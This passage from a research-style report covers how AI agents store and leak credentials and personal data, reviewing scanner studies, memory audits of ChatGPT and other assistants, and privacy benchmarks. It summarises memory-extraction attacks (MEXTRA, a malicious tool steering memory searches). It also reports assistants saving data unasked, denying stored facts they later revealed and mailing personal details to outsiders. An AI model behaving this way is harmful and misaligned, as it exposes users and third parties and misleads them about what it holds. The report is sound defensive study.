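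NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices* describes a scanner that checks new text for 14 patterns typical of keys before the agent changes a memory file. If it finds one, it blocks the entire write and sends the agent an error message. According to NVIDIA, the scanner misses encoded keys, does not run in local mode, and does not catch text that the agent writes directly to a file with a system command.

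Scanners also make mistakes with text they do check. Most of them look for the known shape of a key. For example, one common type of Amazon key is "AKIA" followed by 16 capital letters or digits. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, tested three scanners by placing made-up keys in different surroundings:

- Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, missed six of the nine types of key it could otherwise detect if the next character was a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand. Ampersands often follow keys in web addresses.
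- Mishra's own scanner missed SendGrid keys that ended in a hyphen. The last character of such a key is equally likely to be any of 64 characters, so the scanner would miss 1 key in 64, or about 1.6%.
- TruffleHog, another popular scanner, had no trouble with the surrounding characters, but it detected only six of the ten types of key when each appeared alone. It missed Amazon access keys unless the matching secret key was also there.

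TruffleHog's weakness could matter particularly for memory, because a one-line entry may well contain only a single key. Mishra does not rank the scanners, since ten key types are too few to show which is best.

*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 credentials from live web applications. The best scanner found 77.8%, and another found only 20.6%. Memory entries look different from web code, so these rates may not apply to them. But if the best scanner did equally well on memory entries, it would still miss about two credentials in nine.

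Passwords are harder to catch because they have no standard format. A pattern-matching scanner would miss the one in "the supplier portal password is our street name plus 1987." A language model might catch it, which is one reason to use both a scanner and the model's judgment.

False alarms seem to be a minor problem. The three scanners in Mishra's study raised between 0.03 and 0.23 alerts per thousand lines when run on 292,527 lines of real code. If a scanner wrongly blocks a memory entry, the assistant can usually rewrite it or ask the user, so it makes sense to block anything suspicious.

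Scanning for credentials early is also better, because a check just before the memory write comes too late to keep them out of the transcript and the tool log. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the chat input and offering the user a vault connection instead. Chen and colleagues recommend removing recognizable credentials from a program's output before it enters the model's context.

### Replacing a key that reached memory

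If a key has been stored in an agent's memory, its owner should assume that someone could have copied it, and should cancel and replace it. Deleting the memory entry leaves the copies in transcripts, logs and backups, which may be hard to find and delete. Canceling the key makes every copy useless.

For the accounting key, the company would create a new key with only the permissions the assistant needs, put it in the vault and check that it works. It would then cancel the old key and search the accounting system's records for requests that nobody at the company made. Replacing the key can't reverse a payment a thief has already sent. If there are signs of theft, the company should cancel the old key first, even if this interrupts its work. The remaining copies are still worth deleting, partly so that the assistant doesn't keep trying a cancelled key.

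Developers can easily fix the software and forget the keys it has already saved. Molecules AI's *fix(handlers#2832): extend memory redaction to raw tokens, DB URLs, PEM keys* describes an update to an agent's memory filter, which previously caught keys with a label such as "GITHUB_TOKEN=" and now also catches keys without one. But saved copies of the memory already contained credentials, which the system's operators still had to replace separately.

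Many organizations never replace leaked credentials. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% of leaked secrets that were valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. It puts the share at 77% for secrets from 2025. According to the report, teams avoid replacing keys for fear of breaking systems that depend on them.

Replacing a key is less disruptive with a vault because the key is stored in only one place. With Anthropic's vault, an agent in the middle of a session picks up the new key without a restart. The assistant's memory doesn't need to change either, since its note to "use the accounting connection" is still correct.

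## Personal data about users and other people

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This covers almost everything an assistant might remember about its user, including a preference for morning meetings, as well as information about other people, such as a colleague's medical leave. Once leaked, medical information can't be revoked the way an API key can.

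The law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which cover health, sex life and sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, and biometric data that identifies someone. The medical leave counts as health data. The meeting preference isn't in any special category, but a note that the user keeps Friday afternoons free for prayers would count as data about religious beliefs.

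### What ChatGPT saved about 80 users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined memories that ChatGPT had saved about real people. The researchers recruited 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who requested their data from OpenAI and donated it to the study. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories for 65 of them.

Only 84 of the entries, or 4%, followed a request to remember something. ChatGPT saved the other 96% without being asked. The researchers found requests by searching users' messages for terms such as "remember", "save" and "note that", so they would have missed "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". The terms they list are also all in English, although 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. The true share of unrequested entries may therefore be somewhat lower than 96%, but it would still be a large majority unless the search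 missed a great many requests.

To find sensitive entries, the researchers had GPT-4o label each entry using the GDPR's definitions. It labeled 28% of entries as personal data and 7% as special-category data, most often about health. Of the users with memories, 35% had at least one entry about health.

These percentages are rough. When two of the researchers labeled 100 English entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. The 28% also looks low under the legal definition of personal data, which covers even "User likes Nirvana" when the entry belongs to an identifiable person's account. That figure is probably closer to the share of entries with plainly identifying details, such as names.

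Under OpenAI's stated policy, ChatGPT should not save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. But about 144 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were labeled special-category, and users requested only 84 entries of any kind. If the labels are roughly right, ChatGPT must have saved at least 60 special-category entries without a request.

Some entries were also guesses. GPT-4o classified 77% of entries as repeating or paraphrasing what the user had written, 14% as following logically from it, and 9% as having weak or no support. One entry, "User likes Nirvana", came from a request for "bands like Nirvana". That mistake is harmless, but a similar one could record that a user has bipolar disorder when they had asked about a friend who has it. Some of the 9% may be accurate, because ChatGPT had processed uploaded files that GPT-4o was not given.

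### Testing five assistants with invented people

The donated data shows what ChatGPT wrote with its memory tool, but not what else it could recall, such as anything the dreaming process had inferred. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested what assistants could recall. In June and July 2026, the researchers opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot, and used them as two invented people. Each persona had 83 attributes, including home address, favorite food, income, illnesses and drug use. The researchers chose rare but plausible values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess.

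The assistants learned these details in one of two ways. In ordinary chats, the persona mentioned them while getting help with something else and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the others, the persona pasted in a text, such as one of their own emails, that contained the details along with words like "remember", and asked for a summary or a rewrite.

Next, the researchers deleted the chats but kept the saved memories. They counted an attribute as stored if it appeared in the assistant's memory list, or if the assistant revealed it when asked a general question ("What do you remember about me?") or a specific one ("Do you remember my blood type?"). Finally, they deleted the saved memories too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

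The table's first three columns of figures give percentages of the 83 attributes. The last two give the percentage of replies to specific questions that still revealed the right value after deletion.

| Assistant | Stored after ordinary chats | Visible in the memory list after ordinary chats | Stored after pasted text | Revealed after deletion, ordinary chats | Revealed after deletion, pasted text |
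|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7 | 39.8 | 84.3 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Replika | 59.0 | 38.6 | 47.0 | 13.4 | 17.8 |
| Copilot | 39.8 | 0 | 65.1 | 23.8 | 1.9 |
| Gemini | 33.7 | 0 | 44.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| Claude | 31.3 | 25.3 | 47.0 | 0.6 | 5.0 |

ChatGPT stored the most, including 91% of the health attributes and all of those about finances, drug use and painful events such as divorce. Claude stored the least overall but also stored every financial attribute, so an assistant that stores little may still store sensitive information.

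Users could see only part of what the assistants had stored. ChatGPT listed 33 of its 67 stored attributes, and neither Gemini nor Copilot listed any after ordinary chats. On average, asking specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the lists did. This makes it hard for users to correct or delete what an assistant has stored about them.

Asking the assistant what it has stored is not a reliable check either. When asked directly, Copilot denied having one persona's birth date, but it revealed the date in response to a more manipulative prompt. When the personas pasted in text, Gemini acknowledged saving the details in 82% of attempts, but the later checks found only 45% of the attributes. Claude acknowledged saving them in 21% of attempts, and the checks found 47%.

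Every assistant except Replika stored more from pasted text than from ordinary chats. Claude stored none of the identifiers, such as phone numbers and legal names, after ordinary chats, but half of them after pasted text. Gemini went from storing none of the painful events to storing all of them. The word "remember" may not explain the whole increase, because the pasted texts also packed many details into one message. In a smaller test with 12 attributes, most assistants stored more from pasted text than when the persona explicitly asked them to remember each detail.

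Deleting saved memories worked much better for Claude than for ChatGPT. After ordinary chats, deletion reduced Claude's rate of correct answers to specific questions from 10.1% to 0.6%, but reduced ChatGPT's only from 35.0% to 26.7%. ChatGPT still revealed details such as a persona's bowel disease and drug use. Gemini's option to delete saved memories was unavailable during the test, so the researchers could delete only its chats.

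The last test checked whether stored details could reach someone else. It involved only Gemini, because the other assistants did not send emails on their own. The researchers gave it prompts meant to draw out personal details, and counted a leak when the email received contained an attribute not mentioned in that session. Gemini leaked the attribute in 31.9% of cases, and leaked 59 of the 83 attributes at least once. These included a home address, relatives' names and emergency surgery after a miscarriage. Because the prompts were designed to cause leaks, the results do not measure how often leaks happen in everyday use.

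### What an outside audit can infer

When an assistant correctly recalls a rare fact after the chats containing it are deleted, the company has probably kept the fact somewhere the assistant can reach, but the answer alone doesn't show where. ChatGPT might have a hidden profile of the user, or the system might not have finished removing the deleted chats. Slow deletion could explain both the attributes missing from the memory list and the answers ChatGPT still gave after the researchers had deleted everything. Only someone with access to the company's systems could determine the cause.

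The storage rates could be too low, because an assistant may have a detail and refuse to reveal it. They could also be too high, because some attributes, such as gender or marital status, have only a few possible values, and a lucky guess could look like a memory even though the researchers tried to prevent this. Asking the same questions from new accounts that had never received the details would show how often assistants guess correctly.

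After deletion, Copilot revealed 23.8% of the details it had learned in ordinary chats but only 1.9% of those from pasted text. The cause is hard to determine from outside, but it might be a change Microsoft made between tests or the different kinds of chat. The tests used two personas and free accounts, and the products change often, so the ranking of the five assistants may not hold for long. It is much safer to conclude that a memory list can leave out a lot, and that deleting information does not guarantee that an assistant has lost access to it.

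### People who are not the user

Jarin and colleagues gave the assistants information only about the account holder, but this included relatives' names and a mother's maiden name, and Gemini sent both to an outsider. Real emails, calendars and meeting notes contain far more about other people.

The colleague on medical leave has less protection than the user because the colleague never agreed to let the assistant store anything, cannot open the user's memory list, and may not know the assistant exists. If the assistant misreads "out for treatment of the new software issue" as medical treatment, the user may not notice the error, and the colleague has no practical way to find it.

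The Data Protection Commission, Ireland's privacy regulator, supervises many of the largest technology companies for the EU. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (December 4, 2026), it warns that people who write to someone whose messages are connected to an agent probably don't know that the agent may read what they send. The regulator secured commitments from several companies not to train AI models on private communications. Those commitments don't stop an agent from saving what it reads in its memory, and the regulator is still assessing other risks from agents.

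An agent can protect such people only if it recognizes that they are involved. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 97 invented scenarios in which one person is about to share information that also concerns others, such as a group photo, a contact list or a calendar entry. It draws on contextual integrity, the view that sharing information preserves privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Eight open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families answered nine questions about each scenario, and the largest model from each family graded all the answers, including its own.

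In more than 90% of cases, six of the eight models recognized that the information belonged to several people, but they were worse at identifying those people. The larger Llama did best, correctly identifying the people other than the main subject about 80% of the time, while the other seven models did so at most about 74% of the time. An agent with this weakness might recognize that a calendar is sensitive but overlook a colleague whose leave appears in it.

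The models' judgments about sharing are harder to interpret because sharing was inappropriate in every scenario, so a model that always answered "inappropriate" would have scored 100%. The two largest Qwen models were right in 91% to 96% of cases, compared with about 75% for the larger Llama. The question of whether the information belonged to several people has the same problem, because the right answer was always yes. A Qwen model also wrote the scenarios, which may have raised the Qwen models' scores.

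The tested models are old as of late 2026, and current ones may well do better. The benchmark also measures what models say about sharing information rather than what they save. Hussain and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' answers to privacy questions did not reliably predict how they behaved when carrying out tasks. For example, a model might correctly explain why a colleague's illness is private and still include it in a note about invoices.

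### Storing only what the task needs

The GDPR's principle of data minimization requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for its purpose. To apply it, an agent has to work out what an entry is for. The assistant needs to know who approves invoices this month, and it could save either of these notes:

- "Send approvals to the deputy while the colleague is on medical leave."
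- "Send approvals to the deputy until June 30, then check who approves."

The assistant can get the invoices approved with either note, so mentioning medical leave adds no benefit. Under the rule for weighing benefit against harm, any risk of harm from mentioning it makes the second note better. The second note also has an end date, so the assistant won't keep sending invoices to the deputy after the colleague returns.

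The GDPR prohibits processing special-category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The user's consent covers her own health data but not her colleague's. Another exception may allow the company to record the leave in its personnel system to meet its duties as an employer, but routing invoices is a different purpose.

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, such as keeping a private address book. That exemption wouldn't cover an AI assistant used for office work, or a company that processes data for someone at home, even when that person is exempt.

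Regulators have begun to apply these principles to agents:

- In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office published a report on agents on January 8, 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). NAVEX, a compliance company, quotes its advice that organizations should "have a clear purpose" for the information an agent collects and uses.
- In Spain, the data protection agency's guidance includes a set of measures for memory. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) lists separate compartments, filtering, strict retention periods and the option to turn storage off. It does not cover agents that people use at home.
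- In France, the regulator named persistent memory as one of four risk areas in a note of July 20, 2026. Unless' *What your agent remembers, and for how long* (2026), a software vendor's article, stresses that the note is exploratory and sets no firm expectations.
- The Council of Europe, a body of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, received an expert report on chatbots, retrieval systems and agents in June 2025 and drafted guidelines in August 2026. As Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, reports, the draft asks organizations to keep an inventory of every memory store. It also advises them to separate permission to read data from permission to change, send or delete it. The plan was to adopt the guidelines in November.

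An inventory would help a company answer the colleague's question, "What do you have on me?" But it would not help the assistant decide whether to write the entry in the first place. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), from the board of EU privacy regulators, give more specific advice on a related problem, the collection of training data. They recommend setting precise criteria for what to collect, filtering out certain categories beforehand, and filtering again afterward. A write policy could do the same, for example by excluding other people's health information unless the user asks the assistant to save it.

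Users can also reveal less to the assistant. Dash, Wu and colleagues built a tool that rewords queries before they reach it, changing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?", for example. In a test on about 36 queries, the researchers judged that at least 87% of the reworded versions still got a useful answer. Rewording works well for general advice, but not when the assistant needs to know who the user is.

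### Keeping exact details in a separate store

An assistant can't fill in a reimbursement form without a bank account number, but it doesn't need the number to recommend a restaurant. Wang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, designed a memory system called SP-Mem for this situation. It keeps a vague version of each private detail in searchable memory and the exact version elsewhere. Suppose the user mentions the account that her company pays her expenses into:

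1. A language model extracts facts and relationships from her message, and the system marks private details. It looks for 37 types, including bank accounts, addresses, diagnoses and income.
2. The system replaces each private detail with a less revealing one. It can substitute a made-up name, hide all but the last few characters, turn a number into a range, or have a language model write a more general description. The bank account might become "account ending in 4821".
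3. The vague version goes into searchable memory, and the full number goes into a protected store. A separate layer keeps a key that links the two.
4. When the user makes a request, the system works out what information the task requires. For a restaurant recommendation, it searches only the vague memories.
5. For the reimbursement form, it asks her permission to use the account number. If she agrees, it retrieves that number and no other private details. If she refuses, the assistant does what it can with the vague version.

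Once the user agrees, SP-Mem puts the exact detail in the model's context, and from there it could end up in a transcript or a new memory. A vault for API keys has a similar design but can keep the key from the model entirely.

The researchers tested SP-Mem on 100 invented users, with 21 past conversations and 54 new requests for each. It detected 99.2% of the private details before storage. On requests that needed only the user's preferences, SP-Mem revealed an exact private detail in 0.33% of responses, compared with 16% for a model that had the full conversation history in its context. When a task needed private information but the user refused permission, SP-Mem's rate was about 1.2%.

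SP-Mem never asked for permission unnecessarily, but it failed to ask in 8% to 16% of the cases where it should have, depending on the model. These failures mostly reduce usefulness rather than privacy, because without permission the system uses only the vague version. A user who has already given her account number might get back a form with the number missing.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 compare SP-Mem's answers with those of other systems on tasks that needed no private information or for which the user had given permission. Against the full conversation history, SP-Mem lost 55% of the comparisons on task completion when both used Qwen3-14B, and 29% to 35% with the three other models. Against other memory systems, it won or tied at least 77% of the comparisons, and usually more than 85%. It used 26% to 31% as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the full history,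 but about a quarter more than Mem0.

Much of this loss may therefore come from using a memory system at all, rather than from hiding private details. Comparing SP-Mem with a version that stored everything openly would show how much of the loss the privacy protection causes, but the paper does not report this comparison.

The privacy results are also limited because they count only exact details. A response that mentioned "a chronic illness" instead of the diagnosis would pass, even though several vague details together can identify someone. SP-Mem asks for permission when it uses a private detail, not when it stores one. It exposes less information without necessarily collecting less, so it doesn't replace data minimization.

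SP-Mem also asks the user before using information about other people, such as her colleague's medical leave, even though she can't consent for them. A separate store would still make an accidental leak less likely, but leaving out the reason for the absence would be simpler and safer.

### Does a useful assistant need to know about other people?

People mostly live and work with others, so an assistant that remembered nothing about those people would be of little use. It couldn't remind the user of her sister's birthday, and it might suggest a peanut dish for a friend with a peanut allergy, which could be dangerous. People have kept address books and diaries for centuries without asking permission from everyone in them.

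This is a good argument against banning all entries about third parties, but it doesn't justify saving everything an assistant reads. Unlike a diary, whose owner decides what to write and when to open it, an assistant may save details without being asked, keep them on a company's servers, and bring them up while writing to someone else. The user benefits, but much of the possible harm falls on people who have no say in what is saved.

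The assistant can often remember what to do without remembering why. The entry "No peanuts when Sam comes to dinner" is still health data, but it contains nothing else about Sam's health, and Sam presumably mentioned the allergy so that hosts would act on it. For invoices, the assistant needs to store only the deputy's name and an end date.

Sometimes an assistant needs sensitive details to do its job. A user who manages her father's care may need it to remember his diagnosis, medicines and doctors' names, and a vague record could lead to a serious mistake. The assistant should save the exact information, but only at her request, and keep it out of unrelated tasks. If her father can decide for himself, she should ask his permission first.

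A user might paste a friend's account of a painful divorce into a chat to get help writing a kind reply. The assistant needs the details to write the reply but has no good reason to keep them afterward. If the user later wants help with another message, she can decide again how much of her friend's story to share.

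## How stored information reaches the wrong person or task

An entry can be worth storing but wrong to use for a particular task or reader. Suppose a user has to arrange several weeks of cover for a colleague and asks the assistant to remember the colleague's medical leave. The next day, she asks it to let a supplier know who will approve the next invoice. The leave is relevant to both requests, so a search will probably return it both times, but the supplier has no reason to know about it. Deciding whether to retrieve an entry is therefore separate from deciding whether to store it. Similarity scores aren't enough to make that decision, because they measure how closely an entry matches a query regardless of who will read the answer.

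One stored fact can also reach several observers. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that remembers a medical restriction and uses it to propose an appointment. The company hosting the assistant can see that it read the memory, the booking service sees the chosen time, and a later session can recover the restriction from a summary.

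### Five elements of an appropriate flow

Contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, is a way to judge each use. It describes a flow of information by five elements: sender, recipient, subject (the person the information is about), type of information, and terms of transfer. The flow respects privacy if all five fit the norms of the setting the information came from.

| Element | Arranging cover | Writing to the supplier |
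|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user, through her assistant | The user, through her assistant |
| Recipient | The deputy | The supplier |
| Subject | The colleague | The colleague |
| Type of information | The dates of the absence | The medical reason for the absence |
| Terms of transfer | The colleague told the office so that others could take over the work | The colleague never agreed to tell anyone outside the office |

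A flow of information is inappropriate if even one element of it is wrong. If the assistant told the deputy the colleague's diagnosis, the recipient would be right but the type of information would be wrong. Labeling the entry "private" or "not private" doesn't help much, because whether to share it depends on the task.

### Outsiders who query the agent

The simplest way to get other users' entries is to ask the agent for them. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested an attack called MEXTRA on two agents, one that answers clinicians' questions about health records and one that shops online. Each agent stored 200 earlier requests and retrieved the ones most similar to each new request as examples. The attacker could only send queries, which asked for the retrieved examples in a format the agent could produce. With 30 queries, the researchers extracted 50 stored requests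 from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

The 30 queries retrieved only 55 different requests from the first store and 27 from the second, so the agents revealed nearly everything that reached their context. When the researchers had the health agent search by comparing embeddings instead of spelling, the number of extracted requests fell from 50 to 20 with one embedding model.

MEXTRA depends on all users sharing one store. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), major products now keep a separate store for each user, which defeats this kind of attack. But agents also send remembered details, such as a health condition, to outside tools when they do things like book an appointment. Gao and colleagues tested a malicious tool whose replies steered the agent's memory searches and led it to send back what it found. In simulations, the tool extracted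 80% of the stored records when the user could trigger it without limit, and 47% when the user triggered it 20 times. Separate stores didn't prevent this, because the agent was reading the right user's memory throughout.

### Facts the agent volunteers

An agent can also disclose memories when nobody is attacking it, by putting more into a message than the task needs. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures this. It contains ten invented people with an average of 147 facts each, about areas such as health, money, housing and relationships. Each person has about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease, and each task involves a message to a particular recipient.

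GPT-5 labeled which facts each task required and which would be inappropriate to share. It did this from the viewpoint of three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of privacy to unconcerned, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. An average task had about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold. The tested models received all of a person's memories and wrote each message five times. Another model checked which facts the messages stated in full.

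| Model | Facts revealed inappropriately at least once (%) | Necessary facts included (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 57 |
| o3 | 39 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69 | 58 |

The first column of figures does not show how many messages contained a leak. It counts a fact if even one message, across all the tasks where the model should have withheld it, gave it away. Rare leaks add up quickly on this measure. If each message has a probability p of revealing a fact, and the messages are independent, the chance that at least one of n messages reveals it is

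1 − (1 − p)^n

If each message has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking a fact, the chance of at least one leak in 200 messages is about 18%. GPT-5's cumulative leak rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when it wrote every message five times. For someone who uses an assistant every day, the cumulative rate arguably matters more than the per-message rate, because a recipient can't unlearn a fact.

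Some of the leaks had nothing to do with the task. For example, a message describing symptoms to an emergency room mentioned a withheld $3,500 bonus. In other cases, the information came from the relevant area of the person's life, but the model included too much of it. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 82% of the necessary financial facts but also 14% of the unnecessary ones.

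Instructing GPT-5 to protect privacy made it leak less, but it also left out more of the information the recipient needed. Letting a Qwen model reason before it answered reduced leaks, and the model left out hardly any more of the needed information. GPT-5 also leaked less and left out less than o3, Gemini, Llama and Mistral, so a model doesn't always have to be less useful to protect privacy.

The people in CIMemories are invented, a model assigned the labels, and all the tested models date from 2025 or earlier. Later work suggests that training can either reduce or increase inappropriate disclosure. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to respect contextual integrity, which cut its violation rate after 48 tasks from about 26% to below 5%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful can make it disclose more information unprompted, such as an inheritance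 dispute in a visa application. In *CI-Work*, a benchmark by Fu, Qin and colleagues, workplace agents disclosed sensitive information in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases.

### Harmless entries that combine

Entries that aren't sensitive on their own can be sensitive in combination. Suppose a user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment, and in another session she mentions the code she used to book it. Later she finds a public directory that lists the code as standing for a counseling program at a particular clinic. Together, these entries show that she is going to counseling, where and when. If she then asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent may mention the counseling even though the list doesn't require it.

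*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this risk with MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 invented cases. Each case spreads clues to a secret over four or five sessions. Three models checked that no single session gave the secret away, and at least two of them had to be able to work it out from the full history. Six memory systems then processed the sessions in order and passed up to five entries to Qwen3.5-9B, which carried out an ordinary task. It had instructions not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need.

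The model attempted each task three times. The researchers counted a disclosure if at least two answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date. Disclosure rates ranged from 5.9% with LangMem to 13.9% with A-MEM, compared with 22.9% when the model read the full history and zero when it had no history. With other models of up to 31 billion parameters, the rates for the memory systems ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%.

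Lower disclosure rates do not necessarily mean better protection. LangMem kept the service, place and date in only 60% of trials, so it avoided disclosure partly by losing information. Memory systems can also make a secret easier to spot. Of A-MEM's 40 disclosures, 15 came from cases in which the model did not disclose the secret after reading the full history. AI judges graded all the answers, and the researchers have not yet systematically checked those grades against human judgments.

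A filter that checks each entry separately as the agent saves it would find nothing wrong with a date, a code or a line from a public directory. The agent could compare each new entry with the whole store, which might catch the last clue, but a store of 500 entries contains more than 20 million possible groups of three. The last clue may also appear in a later request or on a web page without ever being saved. Even if the agent noticed the connection, it wouldn't know whether the reader would be the user's doctor, who might need to know about the counseling, or her landlord, who does not.

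### Separate stores and audience limits

Giving each user a separate store prevents one user from searching another's entries, but assistants also take part in group chats and email threads, where people share information on purpose. If an assistant kept a separate store for every conversation, it couldn't use information from a group chat when it later wrote to one member of the group.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes keeping one store and recording an audience for each entry, meaning the people who were present when the assistant learned it. The software may place an entry in the model's context only if

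V ⊆ A

where V is the set of people who can see the current conversation and A is the entry's audience. In other words, everyone now present must have been present then. Suppose the colleague mentioned the leave in a group chat with the user and the deputy. When the assistant writes to the deputy, V contains the user and the deputy, who are both in A, so it can use the entry. In an email thread with the supplier, V contains someone outside A, so the software leaves the entry out. If it can't tell who is present, it supplies only public entries.

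The check happens before the model reads anything, so it doesn't rely on the model to withhold information, which failed almost completely against MEXTRA. Summaries need an audience too, and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) opens a summary that can't be split only to people who were in the audience of every source. If the assistant combined the colleague's leave with the supplier's bank account, only the user could see the result.

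Liu tested the rule on 10,000 invented histories involving several people. None of the 200,000 contexts it produced contained a forbidden entry, while 82% of the contexts from an ordinary search did. The rule excludes forbidden entries by design, so the more informative result is how much useful information it preserved. It placed 97% of the relevant, permitted entries in the top five results, compared with 74% for separate conversation stores and 67% for ordinary search, whose results filled up with similar facts about other people. A simpler system that ranked 20 entries and then removed the forbidden ones also found 97%.

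The rule covers only one of the five elements, the recipient. It would let the assistant mention the leave to the deputy in an unrelated conversation. It also lets the user see everything, so if she asks in a private chat for a draft to the supplier, the leave can enter the model's context. To prevent this, developers would have to count a draft's intended recipient as one of the viewers. The rule can also be too strict, because it withholds a fact from two people who each learned it separately.

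Software must also apply such limits every time it reads from memory. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a live memory service from the company where several of them work. In 72 of 164 searches (44%), the service returned a secret the searching agent should not have seen. A separate test of newly written facts, however, found no leaks between groups of agents in 80 searches. Agents could also fetch another group's entry if they had its ID, because the service checked which customer an agent belonged to but not which group. The company fixed that flaw the next day, and the service blocked all 36 forbidden requests in a retest.

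Access rules are harder to apply when they depend on people's roles and relationships. *GateMem* (2026) tests assistants that many people share, using 2,218 questions set in hospitals, offices, schools and households. For example, a patient's relative may be allowed to know the time of an appointment but not the test results. The table gives percentage results for GPT-5.4 in two of the settings. A violation means the assistant leaked protected information or failed to restrict its answer.

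| What the model received | Medical: permitted questions answered | Medical: violations | Office: permitted questions answered | Office: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 64.8 | 25.0 | 74.0 | 29.8 |
| Search results, using access rules | 37.1 | 10.9 | 76.0 | 19.9 |
| The full history | 91.4 | 10.4 | 89.6 | 33.9 |

Adding access rules to the search reduced violations in both the medical and office settings. In the medical setting, it also eliminated more than two-fifths of the assistant's useful answers, because it removed evidence or made the model refuse people who were entitled to an answer. Giving the model the full history produced much better medical answers with about as few violations, perhaps because the model could see more of the circumstances. In the office setting, however, about a third of the model's answers to restricted questions were violations when it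 had the full history.

### Sorting memories by domain

Stored information about a user's health can distort advice about her career. Limits on who may see an entry don't prevent this when she is the only person in the conversation. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried sorting memories under headings such as health, employment and finance. They tested seven models on PersistBench, the benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues.

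Using headings that a model could add to as needed reduced leakage between domains by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from about 56%. Failures to use helpful memories also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. A fixed set of headings worked less well, and neither version reduced sycophancy much. A similarity threshold cut leakage much further, to 24.4%, but again lost many useful memories.

The headings probably had only a modest effect because every memory stayed in the model's context. Software that loaded only the relevant domain would be stricter, but it would depend on sorting each memory correctly, and many memories belong to more than one domain, such as the colleague's leave, which involves both health and scheduling. Sorting also wouldn't stop GPT-5 from disclosing too much about a person's finances to the financial aid office, since those facts all belong under the same heading.

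### Weakening the links between entries

Yang and colleagues tried five ways to stop harmless entries from combining. The table shows the percentage of MemJoin cases with a disclosure and the percentage of tasks completed, for two of the memory systems.

| Remedy | A-MEM: disclosures | A-MEM: tasks completed | MemGPT: disclosures | MemGPT: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 20.1 | 11.1 | 18.1 |
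| Stronger privacy instructions | 13.2 | 20.2 | 5.9 | 20.9 |
| Masking personal details | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Replacing names and codes that entries share | 5.6 | 19.2 | 1.4 | 20.6 |
| Supplying only the top entry | 0.0 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| Filtering the finished answer | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0.3 | 28.1 |

Replacing shared names and codes makes it harder for the model to tell that two entries concern the same person. Disclosures fell even when the service, place and date remained visible, which suggests that disclosure depends on the links between entries as well as the facts in them. The drawbacks are greater than the table shows, because the model also refused about twice as often and gave less helpful answers on tasks that needed information from memory.

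Filtering the answer looks best, but the filter was a separate model that had information about what each task permitted, and a real system would need a reliable way to get that information. Most of the gain in completed tasks came from tasks that required the answer to leave out unrelated personal information. Completion rates were low in all conditions, at 18.1% even with the full history, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much usefulness is lost.

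### What to settle before saving an entry

In the rule for weighing benefit against harm, p(harm) has to cover every later use of an entry, not just the next one. An entry in a file that loads in every session has hundreds of chances to leak, so even a tiny risk per session adds up. If a sensitive fact is worth keeping, the agent should store it where only the tasks that need it will retrieve it.

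The agent should also record who was present and where the information came from, because this may be impossible to reconstruct later. Liu's system does not save an entry when it can't determine the audience. Noting the purpose, such as "for arranging cover", would help in cases that an audience limit misses, but a model would have to judge whether each new task fits that purpose.

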